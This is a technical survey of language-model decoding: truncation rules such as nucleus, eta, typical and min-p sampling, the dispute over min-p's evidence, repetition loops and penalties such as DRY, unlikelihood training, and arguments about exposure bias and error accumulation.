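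Under this assumption, a token that has zero probability under P* can get its probability only from Q, so that probability must be small. Suppose λ = 0.98, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and Q gives no token more than twice the uniform share. Such a token then has a probability of at most 2 × 0.02 / 50,000 = 0.0000008, and any token above this must be a genuine continuation. Hewitt and colleagues add a second limit, which falls as the entropy of the true distribution rises. If a rule cuts off tokens below the lower of the two limits, every token it keeps is genuine, and it can't safely keep any more.

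By this standard, nucleus sampling discards some tokens it should keep. With p = 0.95, it can discard a token with a probability of nearly 5 per cent, far more than smoothing could explain. For example, when a document starts with "Donald", GPT-2 Large assigns "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so nucleus sampling discards every other next token.

Hewitt and colleagues propose two alternatives. Epsilon sampling keeps every token whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold ε. That works for "Donald" but removes too much after a word such as "The", which thousands of words can follow. Eta sampling therefore lowers the threshold when the entropy H of the model's distribution is high:

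η = min(ε, √ε × exp(−H))

With ε = 0.0009, the threshold is 0.0009 after "Once upon a" and about 0.00004 after "Her favourite book was about". In both cases, eta sampling keeps every suitable token and removes all the others, but these invented distributions separate the two groups much more cleanly than real ones do.

Hewitt and colleagues used MAUVE, an automatic score that rewards generated texts for resembling human ones and for being equally varied. GPT-2 XL scored 0.88 with pure sampling and 0.94 with nucleus sampling, which is further evidence that truncation helps. The differences between truncation rules were smaller, with nucleus, typical, epsilon and eta sampling all scoring within 0.02 of one another at every model size.

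People read the opening of a long document and two possible endings, then judged which ending more plausibly came from the same document. They chose the ending from eta sampling 159 times and the one from nucleus sampling 118 times, with 17 ties. Garcés Arias and colleagues also found that eta sampling ruled out 5.3 per cent of the tokens that human writers chose, against 8.8 per cent for nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, while keeping about the same number of tokens on average. Epsilon sampling ruled out 4.2 per cent at its most permissive setting.

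### The softmax bottleneck

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, derive a guarantee without assuming that the error is uniform. They assume only that the model gives every token at least a fraction c of its true probability. If a token is impossible, meaning its true probability is zero, the true probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1. The model therefore gives those tokens at least c in total and the impossible token at most 1 − c, so any threshold of 1 − c or more removes every impossible token.

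With c = 0.98, that threshold is 0.02. Under Hewitt and colleagues' assumptions, the same 2 per cent of misplaced probability gives a threshold of 0.0000008. The two differ because Finlayson and colleagues allow for the possibility that all of the error falls on one token, whereas Hewitt and colleagues spread it almost evenly. The value that Hewitt and colleagues suggest for ε, 0.0009, is far from both. It discards many good tokens if the error is nearly uniform, and if the error is concentrated on a few tokens, it lets some of them through. Both theories explain why a probability threshold is a sensible kind of rule, but neither can be used to set its value.

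Finlayson and colleagues also identify the softmax bottleneck as a reason why a network must make such errors. At each step, the network summarises the context in a list of numbers, roughly a thousand in GPT-2. It multiplies this list by a fixed matrix W to get scores for about 50,000 tokens, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A thousand numbers can't set 50,000 scores independently. Raising one token's score also changes others, so the network can produce only a small subset of all possible distributions. If the true distribution isn't in that subset, the best the network can do is produce the one with the lowest log loss.

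This limitation leaves a trace that one can use. At the lowest log loss, the model's distribution and the true one must satisfy the equation:

Wᵀ P* = Wᵀ P

The equation means that the probability-weighted average of the tokens' rows in W must be the same for both distributions. If no distribution that gives a particular token zero probability satisfies the equation, that token's true probability must be above zero, however small the model's estimate is.

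In a toy example with three tokens, Finlayson and colleagues assume that no true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's estimate. The tokens' entries in W are 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. The distribution 0, 0.70 and 0.30 satisfies both conditions, so the first token may have a true probability of zero. No distribution that gives zero to the second or third token satisfies both. The rule therefore rejects a token with a probability of 0.33 and keeps one with 0.17, which no probability threshold could do.

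The guarantee assumes that the network has found the lowest possible loss in every context, which real training doesn't achieve. In tests with GPT-2, no rule had the highest MAUVE score at every model size. Human judges preferred the new method to eta sampling by 43 to 38 per cent at one setting and by 48 to 47 at another. The MAUVE score did rise as Finlayson and colleagues used more of the information in W, which suggests that the bottleneck causes some of the errors in the tail. The method has to solve an optimisation problem every few tokens, and at strict settings it sometimes rejects the entire vocabulary.

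### Locally typical sampling

Nucleus sampling always keeps the most probable token, but locally typical sampling need not. To make each word about as informative as expected, it ranks tokens by the distance between their information, −log P(x), and the entropy H,

|−log P(x) − H|

and keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen amount τ.

In the train example, the entropy is 1.14. "Strike" carries 1.20 units of information, "snow" 0.69, "fog" 1.90 and "king" 3.00, so "strike" ranks first because it is closest to the entropy. With τ = 0.2, the rule keeps only "strike" and drops "snow", the most probable token. With τ = 0.9, it keeps "strike", "snow" and "fog", the same tokens that nucleus sampling keeps with p = 0.9.

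At such high settings, the two rules also behave almost identically on human-written text. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that typical sampling with τ = 0.9 rules out 8.8 per cent of the tokens people chose, the same as nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. With τ = 0.2, typical sampling rules out 54.9 per cent, even though it is meant to imitate human word choice.

In *Locally Typical Sampling*, human judges rated stories from a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large. Stories generated with locally typical sampling at τ = 0.2 averaged 4.15, with a standard error of 0.02. Nucleus sampling, top-k and pure sampling all averaged 4.13, and human-written stories averaged 4.12. These ratings are too close to show that one rule is better than another. They also show no harm from the tail of unlikely tokens that pure sampling keeps, perhaps because fine-tuning on stories had made the model's probabilities more reliable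 for that kind of text.

### Min-p and the dispute over its evidence

Min-p sampling sets its threshold in proportion to the probability of the most likely token:

keep x if P(x) ≥ p_base × max P

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, designed min-p for high temperatures and recommend a p_base between 0.05 and 0.1 for most purposes. One of their examples is a sentence about rainbows that ends with "the refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". At temperature 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 per cent and "water" 0.1 per cent. At temperature 3, these become 34.4 and 3.4 per cent. So much probability has moved into the tail that nucleus sampling includes "water", "sunshine" and even "a" to reach its quota. Min-p with p_base = 0.1 sets its threshold at 3.44 per cent and keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

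Nguyen and colleagues tested the rule on several models and tasks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are the percentages of correct answers from Mistral 7B:

| Temperature | No truncation | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.2 |

Min-p clearly loses less accuracy than nucleus sampling as the temperature rises. But it is still most accurate at 0.7, where nucleus sampling is just as accurate, so someone who only wants correct answers has no reason to raise the temperature. The argument for min-p depends on the extra variety at higher temperatures being worth the errors, as it might be in fiction. To support this, Nguyen and colleagues relied on human ratings of stories, and reported that min-p consistently scored higher than nucleus sampling.

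The paper was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined its evidence and rejected its main conclusions. They found that the original paper had left out a third of the human ratings, those for sampling without truncation. With these included, they compared min-p with both alternatives on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 comparisons. After a correction for the number of tests, only its advantage in quality over sampling without truncation at temperature 3 remained significant.

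They also argue that min-p benefited from more tuning, since a rule looks better if researchers try more settings and report the best result. They ran nine models on GSM8K, in both base and instruction-tuned versions, with 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation rule. When they gave every rule the same number of attempts, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format. With a different format, min-p did better than the other rules for 2 of 12 models.

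The dispute also involved the paper's claim that more than 54,000 software repositories used min-p, which reviewers had cited as evidence of the method's value. The figure came from a text search for "min-p", which returns many false matches, and Nguyen and colleagues withdrew it.

Min-p's developers have not withdrawn their conclusions. A later version of their paper adds the missing ratings, reports a second human study and points to replications by other developers. In the added ratings for the more diverse setting at temperature 1, stories averaged 7.96 out of 10 for quality without truncation, 7.67 with nucleus sampling and 8.02 with min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that in the second study, too, min-p leads mainly under conditions where every rule scores worse than it does elsewhere. They accept that the data are weak evidence of a benefit at high temperatures, and they limit their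 conclusions to the evidence they re-examined.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether high temperatures are worth using, and less about the measurements. Nobody has shown a clear advantage for min-p at ordinary temperatures. Min-p does preserve accuracy that nucleus sampling loses at high temperatures, but lowering the temperature also preserves it.

### Truncation at the temperatures people use

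Typical temperature settings are fairly low. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) reports several defaults and recommendations as of July 2026. The configuration file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sets the temperature to 0.6, and Mistral's model cards recommend 0.15 for its instruction-tuned models. The default is 0.8 in llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, and 1.0 in OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs.

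A truncation rule has less probability to remove at a low temperature, which already makes unlikely tokens rarer. In the "Once upon a" example, the 1,000 unsuitable tokens together have 2 per cent of the probability at temperature 1, 0.02 per cent at 0.7 and 19 per cent at 1.3.

La Rosa's experiment fits this calculation. It compared thirteen open instruction-tuned models at these three temperatures on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a test with ten-option questions. Six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. Many more of the six models' outputs ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, but the models did not give more wrong answers.

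For the fragile models that La Rosa tested with truncation, every rule improved accuracy at temperature 1.3, and the best one brought it back to within six points of its level at 0.7. For the models that kept their accuracy, no rule was reliably better than sampling without truncation at 0.7 or 1.0, and the largest gain was 3.3 points. With only 50 questions per task, the experiment can't rule out gains of up to 9 points.

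Temperature 1 was generally safe, but Llama-3.1-8B had already lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro at that setting, and min-p raised its score by about 11 points. Hermes-3-8B, which other developers trained from the same base model, lost only half as much accuracy as Llama-3.1-8B between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3. Later training can therefore change how much harm unlikely tokens do, and results for assistants may not apply to their base models.

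Newer rules try to keep the same tokens at any temperature. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) cuts off the tokens that come after a sharp drop in the ranked scores, and reports good text even at extreme temperatures. But as La Rosa points out, its comparison on GSM8K begins at temperature 1, where top-k, nucleus sampling and min-p score within a point of one another, and the rules' scores diverge only above temperature 2.

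### Fluent text and the wrong task

Truncation can help only when the unwanted tokens are improbable, so it doesn't prevent off-task continuation. In the earlier example, an answer followed a bare question about the capital of Australia only 29 per cent of the time, because the prompt looked like part of an exam sheet or a forum thread. The tokens that begin another exam question are probable in that context, so every truncation rule keeps them. A perfect model with nucleus sampling would still write a fluent exam sheet.

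Truncation can make the right response impossible. For example, if the tokens that begin an answer have a combined probability of 4 per cent and each ranks below the tokens that begin a question, nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 could remove all the answer tokens. Pure sampling would still begin an answer about once in 25 attempts.

A strict cutoff can help the model stay on task once the prompt has made the task clear. Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large a prompt that called for the capitals of countries. Nucleus sampling allowed only the correct capital as the next word, while epsilon and eta sampling also allowed words that broke the pattern. They conclude that nucleus sampling may be better for answering questions, though elsewhere they criticise it for discarding fairly probable tokens.

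## Penalties on repetition, and loops that sampling cannot leave

Once a text has begun to repeat itself, truncation may make the loop impossible to leave, because it removes unlikely tokens and the tokens that would end the loop are unlikely.

### How long a loop lasts

While a model stays in a loop, its context is completely predictable: the opening, then a known number of copies of the same unit. Its next-token probabilities are therefore fixed too, and Chen and Wang use them to calculate how long a loop will last without generating any text. If the context already contains k copies, the chance of at least m more is

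P(m more copies) = Π_j Π_l q(j, l)

Here j runs over the next m copies, l runs over the tokens of the unit, and q(j, l) is the probability the decoding rule gives the token that continues the loop.

Suppose the repeated unit has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.99. Under pure sampling, the probability of ten more copies, or 100 tokens, is 0.99¹⁰⁰, which is 37 per cent. The model would complete between nine and ten more copies on average. Under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, each loop token is the only token in the nucleus, so its probability becomes 1 and sampling cannot leave the loop.

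Chen and Wang call a position locked if the decoding rule leaves only the token that continues the loop. For nucleus sampling with p above 1/2, this happens exactly when the model gives that token a probability q of at least p. No other token can then have more than 1 − q, which is below 1/2, so the loop token ranks first and reaches the threshold p by itself. If q is below p, the nucleus must include another token. Min-p locks a position when every other token has less than p_base times the loop token's probability. A loop is inescapable only if every position stays locked, because one unlocked position per copy gives sampling a chance to leave.

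Lowering the temperature before truncation makes locking easier. At a temperature of 0.7, a token with an original probability of 0.823 locks under p = 0.9. Pure sampling never locks, because every token keeps some probability.

Chen and Wang tested 150 repeated units on each of their eleven instruction-tuned models to see how often loops lock. Under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, 71 to 100 per cent of the units, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten measured repetitions. Half of the ordinary sentences had locked at every position after 5 to 71 copies. No units were locked throughout the last ten repetitions under pure sampling.

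The researchers built these loops themselves, and a model writing freely might never produce the fifth copy. The lock condition also applies to base models, but the experiment doesn't show how often their loops meet it.

Chen and Wang also let models write freely in response to prompts for JSON, tables, lists and similar formats. The table shows how many outputs out of 360 looped until the 3,000-token limit.

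| Decoding | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's settings (temperature 0.6, with truncation) | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

Removing truncation helped much less than raising the temperature. A loop with a tiny chance of ending at each repetition will usually still run past the 3,000-token limit, so most of these loops could reach it without truncation removing every token that would end them.

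### Fixed and growing penalties

The usual remedy is to lower the scores of tokens that the model has already used. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide to its programming interface, gives this formula for two such penalties:

z′_v = z_v − α_frequency × c_v − α_presence × [c_v > 0]

Here z_v is the logit of token v, c_v is the number of times the model has sampled it, and the bracket equals 1 if c_v is above zero. The presence penalty is the same after one use as after fifty, while the frequency penalty grows with every use. OpenAI suggests coefficients of about 0.1 to 1 and warns that values up to 2 can noticeably degrade the text.

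Subtracting d from a token's logit lowers its log-odds by at most d. The position therefore stays locked under nucleus sampling if

log(q / (1 − q)) − d ≥ log(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2.2. A presence penalty of 1 raises the probability that guarantees a lock from only 0.90 to 0.96, and a penalty of 3 raises it to 0.9945. Self-reinforcement takes loops past these levels, to median log-odds of 6 to 18 after 200 copies.

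A frequency penalty of 0.5 would eventually overcome even log-odds of 18. If the token occurs once per copy, the penalty exceeds the necessary 15.8 after 32 copies, assuming the rest of the probability lies on tokens the text has not yet used. The penalty also applies to other tokens that have appeared often, so escaping the loop depends on a reasonably probable new token.

Many programs count only recent tokens, which limits the total frequency penalty. llama.cpp counts the last 64 by default. A token that occurs once in a ten-token loop appears six or seven times in that window, so a frequency penalty of 0.5 per occurrence adds up to at most 3.5.

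Chen and Wang's measurements show how fixed and growing penalties differ. The table gives the range across the eleven models, all with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. DRY penalises the continuation of a repeated sequence.

| Penalty | Units still locked at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 71–100% |
| Presence, 1.0 | 19–100% |
| Frequency, 0.5, last 64 tokens | 15–99% |
| Multiplicative, 1.1, last 64 tokens | 7–99% |
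| Frequency, whole context | 0% |
| DRY, last 4,096 tokens | 0–2% |

Gemma-2-2B gave the lowest values in the second, third and fourth rows. In the other ten models, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77 per cent of units locked.

A frequency penalty over the whole context also grows for commas, articles and anything else the text needs. In Chen and Wang's free-writing test, a penalty of just 0.1 over 4,096 tokens cut the number of Llama outputs that looped to the limit from 54 to 7, but the average share of the requested items that Llama produced fell from 66 to 43 per cent. In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) ignore distant tokens to make the penalty's strength easier to choose, and add a correction for the overly short sentences that excessive penalties cause. Ignoring distant tokens protects ordinary words, but it also limits how large the penalty on a long loop can grow.

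### The multiplicative penalty

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, proposed dividing the logits of used tokens by a number θ. They recommended θ of about 1.2 with greedy decoding, and noted that the method works only if the model's distribution is reliable enough. Division has a flaw: it moves a negative logit closer to zero, which makes the token more probable. Current programs therefore divide positive logits and multiply negative ones:

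z′ = z / θ if z ≥ 0, and z′ = z × θ if z < 0

Hollows (2026) points out in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* that this penalty still has a problem, because it depends on where zero falls among the logits. That position is arbitrary, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose a used token has a logit of 10 and a new one has 8. Dividing the used token's logit by θ = 1.3 lowers it to 7.7, which makes the new token more likely. Subtracting 9 from both original logits gives 1 and −1 without changing the probabilities. The same penalty then lowers the used token's logit only to 0.77, so it remains more likely than the new one.

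Hollows ran greedy decoding on five models with 5 added to every logit, then with 5 subtracted. With no penalty, the two outputs were identical. With θ = 1.3, between 58 and 96 per cent of the tokens differed, mostly because an early difference changed the text that followed. The same setting can therefore be mild for one model and severe for another, so a recommended value is hard to transfer between models.

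### DRY

Presence, frequency and multiplicative penalties respond to repeated tokens, although a loop consists of a repeated sequence. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, describe and test DRY, which penalises a token only if it would continue a sequence that has occurred before. For each candidate, let n be the length of the longest passage at the end of the context that also occurred earlier, followed by that candidate. If n is at least a, DRY changes the logit to

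z′ = z − λ × bⁿ⁻ᵃ

The standard settings are λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2. In the looping answer about the blue sky, each word and full stop counts as one token for this example. When the model has written "because air scatters blue" for the second time, "light" would extend a match of four tokens, so its penalty is 0.8 × 1.75², or about 2.5. At the same point in the next copy, the match is twelve tokens long and the penalty is about 216, which practically rules the word out.

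In tests on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Weidmann and colleagues measured how often a new token extended an earlier run of at least four tokens. DRY reduced this from 12.4 to 6.5 per cent of steps. A control that penalised random tokens equally often left it at 12.1 per cent, so DRY's reduction came from matching the sequence.

DRY protects formatting with "sequence breakers", which by default are line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. A match can't extend across a breaker, and DRY never penalises the breakers themselves. On formatting tasks, DRY penalised a structurally necessary token at 28.4 per cent of steps without sequence breakers and 1.2 per cent with them.

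But breakers also stop the penalty from growing. If the longest stretch without a breaker contains g tokens, the match can't exceed g − 1, and the penalty can't exceed λ × b^(g−1−a). With the standard settings, this limit is 4.3 for g = 6 and 13.1 for g = 8. Chen and Wang tested this by inserting a colon after every g tokens of ordinary sentences. Of the units that nucleus sampling had locked, 61 per cent stayed locked under DRY with g = 6, but only 0.2 per cent with g = 8. When six models wrote freely with DRY on, all 199 loops had a g of 7 or less. JSON records and short lines are particularly prone to these loops.

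Chen and Wang propose a count-based penalty to close this gap. It counts earlier places where the same 24 tokens led to the same next token, ignoring breakers, and the penalty triples with each further recurrence after the second. Across five models and 1,800 structured outputs, 319 looped to the limit with no penalty, 150 with DRY, one with the count-based penalty alone, and none with both penalties.

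### What penalties cost

A repetition penalty can make JSON invalid, because JSON has to repeat its quotation marks, commas and braces. Hollows asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for JSON objects that followed 200 real-world specifications. Without a penalty, 97 per cent of the outputs were valid. A multiplicative penalty of 1.1 reduced this only to 95.5 per cent, but a penalty of 1.3 reduced it to 23 per cent.

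A strong penalty can cause the runaway output it is supposed to prevent. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, prompted Gemma 4 E4B to write a program in Rust. When the penalty was 1.3, 22 of 30 outputs ran to the maximum length with increasingly broken syntax. The model had begun to replace the real command "writeln!" with an invented one, "writable!". The same penalty turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". A penalty of 1.15 did not affect the code.

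The evidence on how DRY affects reasoning is mixed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems. The first row comes from Weidmann and colleagues, and the others come from Chen and Wang.

| Model and test | No penalty | DRY |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4 | 91.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4 | 78.3 |
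| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2 | 38.8 |

Derivations constantly reuse expressions, and DRY starts to penalise them after a match of only two or three tokens. In one case, Qwen derived (a + 5)(b + 2) correctly and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its answer. Chen and Wang applied DRY to the previous 4,096 tokens, whereas Weidmann and colleagues used 1,024. Reducing the range to 1,024 raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 by 5 points, but it was still 9 points lower than without DRY. The larger model may be more robust, but nobody has tested it on the harder problems. With the count-based penalty alone, all four of Chen and Wang's scores stayed within a point of those without a penalty, probably because derivations rarely repeat 24 tokens exactly.

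Users sometimes want repetition, and a penalty that looks only at the text so far cannot distinguish requested repetition from a loop. When Chen and Wang asked models to repeat a sentence several times or write a song with a recurring chorus, the models did so in more than 90 per cent of cases without a penalty and about 10 per cent with DRY. In related tasks that required the same note in every record, the models inserted extra spaces into later copies, which broke the match. In a stricter copying test, the count-based penalty alone recovered only about half of the successes that DRY had lost.

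### Unlikelihood training

According to *LZ Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025), better training has largely removed the need for repetition penalties in recent frontier chat models. Smaller models can still loop badly. When Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 E2B to list the 88 constellations, it looped in 7 of 8 attempts with ordinary nucleus sampling. In one of those 7, every entry from 48 to 88 was "Volans".

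An early attempt to fix repetition in training was unlikelihood training, from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. It adds a second term to the log loss at each step:

loss = −log P(true next token) − α × Σ_{c in C} log(1 − P(c))

C contains all the tokens in the preceding context except the true next one. With α = 1, the penalty for a wrong repeat is 0.11 if the model gives it a probability of 0.1, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.9.

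This changes what the best possible model would predict. Suppose only one token from the context could come next, and human writers repeat it with probability r. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

P / (1 − P) = r / ((1 − r) × (1 + α))

With α = 1, a token that people repeat half the time gets a probability of one third. Its log-odds fall by log 2, or 0.69, as they would under a presence penalty of 0.69. In this simplified case, the method builds a fixed penalty into the model, so sampling could still get stuck in a strong enough loop.

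The first stage also trains only on human text, which differs from what the model writes, so Welleck and colleagues added a second stage that trains on the model's own output. The model continues 50-word openings by 100 words with greedy decoding, and the loss penalises every word that belongs to a repeated sequence. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were duplicates within a continuation, for models trained on Wikitext-103.

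| Training | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| With the penalty on context words | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| With the penalty on the model's own repeats | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| With both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

The second stage took only 1,500 updates, and it also cut duplicates in GPT-2's output from 50.6 to 4.2 per cent. When both models used beam search, crowdworkers preferred text from the model with both penalties to text from the original model in 82 per cent of comparisons. When the original model used nucleus sampling instead, they preferred the penalised model's text in 59 per cent, a preference that was not statistically significant, although a small group of language researchers preferred it in 83 per cent.

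Welleck and colleagues conclude that the log loss is a primary cause of degeneration. Their results do show that the loss barely reflects repetition, since models with similar perplexity differed greatly in how much they repeated. But penalising repeats should reduce them whatever their cause, so the fact that it worked is weak evidence about the cause. The continuations were also only 100 words long, too short to show whether sampling could still leave a loop after many more copies.

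Lin, Han and Joty (2021), in *Straight to the Gradient*, repeated the first stage with their own model and found a larger increase in perplexity, from 13.2 to 16.1. Duplicate three-word sequences fell only from 42.4 to 29.1 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent in human text. They did not test the second stage, which had produced most of the improvement.

Lin and colleagues also argue that when a wrong repeat is very probable, unlikelihood training can push down the true next token. This appears to confuse the size of the gradient with its direction. With one penalised token n, the update to the true token's logit is proportional to

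1 − P(true) + α × P(true) × P(n) / (1 − P(n))

which is always positive, so training raises that logit.

Xu and colleagues targeted self-reinforcement more directly by training models on artificially repeated sentences and penalising the probability of repeating them. This reduced repetition without worsening perplexity.

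## Exposure bias and whether errors accumulate

The second stage of unlikelihood training is unusual because the model learns from text it wrote itself, whereas in pretraining a base model learns to predict each token from the preceding words of an existing document.

Teacher forcing means training a model to predict each token from the true preceding tokens, even where it would have written something different. Exposure bias is the resulting mismatch between the human-written prefixes used in training and the model-written prefixes used in generation. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that early mistakes become part of the input and can grow quickly, because they may put the model in a situation that never occurred in training. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with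 Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced the term exposure bias. Both groups worked on tasks such as image captioning with recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time.

Nobody disputes that the mismatch exists, since an imperfect model's text differs from human text. It is less clear that the model predicts noticeably worse after its own text, and even less clear that the damage grows as the text gets longer.

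### What a perfect model would do

A perfect model has no exposure bias under pure sampling, because the prefixes it generates are just like those it trained on. The other explanations apply even to a perfect model. It would still continue an exam sheet with another question, and greedy decoding would still make a perfect model of the biased coin produce only heads.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, question whether teacher forcing is biased at all. Adding up the log loss over a text gives −log P(text), so training minimises the divergence

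KL(P_human ‖ P_model) = Σ P_human(text) × log [P_human(text) / P_model(text)]

where the sum runs over all texts. P_model is exactly the distribution that pure sampling draws from. The objective therefore already concerns what the model will write, even though all the prefixes come from people. Exposure bias can only affect how a model fails when it falls short of that objective.

Exposure bias does harm only if the model also predicts worse after the kinds of text it generates too often. He and colleagues construct a toy case in which human texts consist of two letters, each A or B with equal probability. The model starts with A nine times in ten. It also follows A with another A nine times in ten (the paper prints 0.5, apparently a slip, since 0.9 reproduces its results), but its predictions after B are correct. Its average error on the second letter is 0.2 when a human wrote the first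 letter and 0.36 when the model did. He and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce such a model, because one that overuses A has presumably seen many texts starting with A and learned what follows.

This argument is less convincing for the unreliable tail of the model's distribution, because pure sampling keeps drawing rare tokens from it and the model was trained on few examples of text that continues after them.

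### The (1 − e)ⁿ argument

A popular argument holds that long texts are bound to fail. If each token has a chance e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is free of errors with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, the chance of making no errors is 37 per cent over 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 over 1,000 tokens. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, name the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those who have suggested that the build-up of errors is a fundamental limitation.

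The arithmetic is correct, and the same calculation showed earlier why pure sampling rarely avoids the tail for 200 tokens. But it doesn't describe exposure bias, because a constant e means the model is no more likely to make a mistake after a flawed prefix than after a sound one. Exposure bias would raise e only after the first error, so it wouldn't change the chance of making no errors at all.

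The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose 1 per cent of tokens are wrong on average, but errors come in runs of ten. A run starts about once every thousand tokens, so roughly 90 per cent of 100-token texts contain no errors. If mistakes lead to more mistakes, then at the same average error rate fewer texts have errors, but those texts contain more of them.

There is some evidence that factual errors depend on earlier ones. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), researchers changed one fact that a model had already stated in its answer. The share of answers with at least one later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 per cent, and the average number of false claims fell from 1.70 to 0.75. But whether the inserted fact was true made no detectable difference, and the models did not know the facts in question. Nearly all of the original answers contained a later error, so part of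 the fall may come from giving the model another attempt.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that some tokens matter much more than others and that a model can make small mistakes without losing coherence. If only one token in ten can spoil a text, a 1,000-token text has 100 chances to fail, and its probability of success rises from 1 in 23,000 to 37 per cent.

The paper also argues that if errors compounded uniformly, sampling several answers and taking the most common one could not improve accuracy, as it often does. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if 37 per cent of answers are right and the wrong ones are all different, the most common answer will usually be right. The objection holds only for answers so long that the formula predicts almost none will be correct.

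The assumption that matters most is that a text can't recover. Suppose a text goes off track with probability e at each step, and a text that is off track returns with probability r. In the long run, the share of tokens written while off track is

e / (e + r)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this is 9 per cent, however long the text becomes. Almost every long text contains an error, but at any given point most texts are on track. If r is zero, every text eventually goes off track and stays there. The formula for the probability of an error-free text is the same whether or not r is zero, so it can't be used to tell a few scattered slips from a complete breakdown.

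What counts as recovery depends on the task. A story can continue normally after an odd word, while a proof may never recover from a false step. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) restates the argument about corrupted prefixes but judges whether the whole output is acceptable within a chosen tolerance, which for code might be a number of failed tests.

### The quadratic bound

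Research on imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's decisions, analyses error accumulation more carefully. Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The recordings show what to do in the middle of the lane, but if the car drifts towards the edge of the road, it faces situations the driver never met. Training on such recordings alone is called behaviour cloning. Next-token prediction is a special case in which human writers are the expert and the text so far is the situation.

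Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the learner's extra cost that grows with the square of the length. The idea is simple. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability e at each step as long as it is in situations that the expert would meet. In the worst case, a mistake at step t spoils that step and all the later ones, n − t + 1 in total. Adding up over all steps gives

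e × (n + (n − 1) + … + 1) = e × n(n + 1) / 2

This never exceeds n²e. Without any accumulation, the expected number of mistakes would be ne.

A follow-up by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gives a formula from an earlier example of this quadratic growth. The formula applies to a learner that should keep repeating one of two symbols but switches symbols with probability e at each step. After one switch, every symbol is wrong until the learner switches back. With e = 0.01, the learner averages 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps, 1.9 in 20 and 29 in 100. A learner that always saw the correct previous symbol would average 0.1, 0.2 and 1.

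The number of mistakes can grow with the square of the text's length, but the probability that a text contains any mistake can't exceed ne. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), which applies the analysis to student models trained on a teacher model's solutions, seems to confuse the two. It states that the total variation distance between the student's and teacher's distributions over whole texts can grow with the square of length. Under the paper's assumption, this distance is at most ne, and only the errors summed along the student's own text can grow quadratically.

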